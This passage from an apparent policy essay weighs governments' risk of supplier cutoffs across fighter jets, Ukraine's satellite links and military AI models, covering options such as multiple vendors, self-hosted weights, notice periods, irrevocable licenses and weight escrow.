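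Portugal's defense minister, Nuno Melo, said in March 2025 that America's recent behavior had made it harder for Portugal to choose a fighter, because a buyer needs its allies to be predictable. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, submitted an offer in July 2026. In October Portugal's foreign minister confirmed that the country was also seriously considering the F-35, the Eurofighter and the Gripen E.

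Spain's defense ministry said in August 2025 that it would choose between the Eurofighter and a planned European fighter. The government wanted to spend most of its new defense money in Europe. That policy supports jobs as well as independence, so it is hard to tell how far fear of a cutoff influenced the decision. The choice will hurt the navy, because no European fighter can replace the aging Harriers on its small carrier.

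These decisions are weaker evidence of how much governments fear a cutoff than they might seem. Suppose a government thinks the F-35 is worth 20 units more than the best alternative, counting price and performance over 30 years, and that a cutoff would do 200 units of harm. It should buy the F-35 unless it puts the chance of a cutoff above 10%. A government that put the chance at 8% would be seriously worried but would still buy it. If it already had a fleet of F-35s, switching to a different fighter would require new training and spare parts, which might raise the F-35's advantage to 40 units and the threshold to 20%.

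Denmark's order therefore shows only that other considerations mattered more to its leaders, not that they trusted Washington. The decisions of Portugal and Spain, which did not yet fly the F-35, are better evidence of how new buyers judge the risk. Defense ministries may also prepare for a cutoff without changing aircraft, for example by buying more spare parts or training more mechanics, and they would have little reason to announce it.

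Buyers also consider performance and alliance ties. Theo Francken, Belgium's defense minister, said in 2025 that Vladimir Putin feared the F-35 and not its European rivals, because it was hard to see. Britain said in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As and join NATO's nuclear mission. One version of the F-35 can carry American B61-12 nuclear bombs, as Cook notes, and the European fighters now on offer cannot.

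Some governments may also hope that buying American weapons will make the United States more willing to defend them. Florence Parly, then France's defense minister, mocked this idea in 2019 by saying that NATO's promise of mutual defense was in Article 5, not "Article F-35". If a purchase does win some goodwill, it makes a cutoff less likely but more harmful. Governments that trust the United States may find this trade-off worthwhile, but it is riskier for those that expect US goals to change.

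### Other satellite links for Ukraine

Ukraine has had far fewer options for satellite service than Europe has for fighter jets. Its main existing alternative to Starlink has been OneWeb, a network of about 650 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. In April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive told Reuters that Germany had been paying for Ukraine's use of OneWeb for about a year. Ukraine then had fewer than 1,000 OneWeb terminals and about 50,000 Starlink terminals. Eutelsat hoped to supply 5,000 to 10,000 more OneWeb terminals.

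Even that number would not have replaced Starlink. OneWeb has far fewer satellites and less capacity, and its terminals are more expensive and generally larger, which makes them harder to put on a small drone. If Starlink were shut off completely, a few thousand OneWeb terminals could keep some headquarters, hospitals and government offices connected and protect Ukraine from the worst effects, but they would do little for its fast drones.

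The European Union is building IRIS², its own network of about 290 satellites. It signed the contract in December 2024, at an expected cost of about €10.6 billion, and planned full service for around 2030. Ukraine is not an EU member and would need an agreement to use the network. Even if IRIS² is on time, full service would begin about four years after the Starshield limits did.

Governments can replace Starlink faster after a cutoff if they pay for a backup service in advance. A unit with a OneWeb terminal already set up can switch within minutes, whereas one that orders a terminal after the cutoff must wait for delivery and training. Radio relays and fiber-optic cable can also serve as backups over short distances. The drawback is that most of this equipment sits idle while Starlink works.

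### Safeguards for military AI

A military can buy AI models from several developers more easily than it can buy several kinds of fighter jet. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI, the same limit as Anthropic's. Having other vendors helped it exclude Anthropic. Even with a second contract in place, staff still have to test the new model separately and adapt the software around it before the military can use it.

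Several vendors may also share one weak point. In the earlier example, the chance of a cutoff over a year was 3% for an AI developer and 2% for the cloud company that ran its model, or about 4.9% in all. If a military adds a second developer with the same 3% risk on the same cloud, the chance of losing both models is

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.03) ≈ 2.1%

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the cloud company. To reduce it, the military would have to run the second model somewhere else. A single order from Washington could still stop both models for a foreign military if both suppliers were American.

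A military can avoid depending on a live service by running a model on its own computers. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a French AI developer, to give the armed forces and several public research bodies access to its models on French infrastructure. Hosting the models there keeps the data in France and makes a foreign shutdown harder. Whether the ministry could keep using a model after the agreement ended would depend on the license and on who held the weights.

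France still depends on foreign hardware, since most computers used for advanced AI contain American-designed chips. If Washington blocked chip sales to France, the computers already there would keep working, and their owners would have time to look for alternatives. A chip cutoff would therefore take effect slowly, like a cutoff of aircraft parts.

Open-weight models are a less expensive way to keep access after a cutoff, though the military still has to test and secure the model and pay for the computers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Western militaries may refuse to use them. An enemy can also use the same published model, and its developer has no duty to fix faults or release another version.

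Holding a model's weights protects a military from losing that model, but not from falling behind. Unlike aircraft parts, weights do not wear out, and the military can copy them onto more computers. But they are closer to a finished aircraft than to the drawings and factory that produced it, because they do not include the developer's training data, experimental results or staff. The military can train the model further on its own documents, which may make it much better at particular jobs. To build a successor that matches the leading models, the military would need either enormous computing power and its own researchers, or another developer.

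In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth asked for the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A copy of last year's weights cannot meet that requirement. As a military places more value on new models, it will depend more on developers for a continuing supply.

Contracts can at least delay a cutoff. Cursor's agreement with OpenAI required up to 76 days' notice (about two and a half months) before OpenAI ended access. If a military needs six months to replace a model and suffers 10 units of harm for each month without one, 76 days' notice would reduce the harm from 60 units to about 35. Six months' notice would remove almost all of it. Notice of smaller changes also helps, because it lets a military test a new version before relying on it.

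American rules that guard against a cutoff are uneven. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to make it easier to move their data and models between vendors, and to ask for notice before a vendor adds new AI features. That guidance does not cover national security systems, where an unexpected change could do the most damage. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" covers what the military may do with a model but does not by itself guarantee that the model will remain available.

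In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause that went further. It would have required vendors to give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI systems for any lawful purpose, and would have barred those systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. These terms were aimed at the kind of limits Anthropic had set, though the agency mainly serves civilian buyers.

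An irrevocable license would make it unlawful for a vendor to withdraw permission, but it would not stop the vendor from disconnecting a hosted model. The government could then ask a court to order the service restored, or use emergency powers, but either might take longer than a military operation. The same license is more valuable for a model on the government's own computers, because the vendor cannot shut the model off remotely and loses the legal right to demand that the government stop using it.

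The military and the developer could also place the weights with a third party, which would release them to the military if the developer stopped the service. Software companies have long used similar arrangements, known as escrow, for source code. The military would need computers ready to run the model and would have to rehearse using it without the developer's help. The developer would have to trust the third party to protect its most valuable property from theft. A foreign military would also want the third party and the computers to be beyond the reach of the developer's government.
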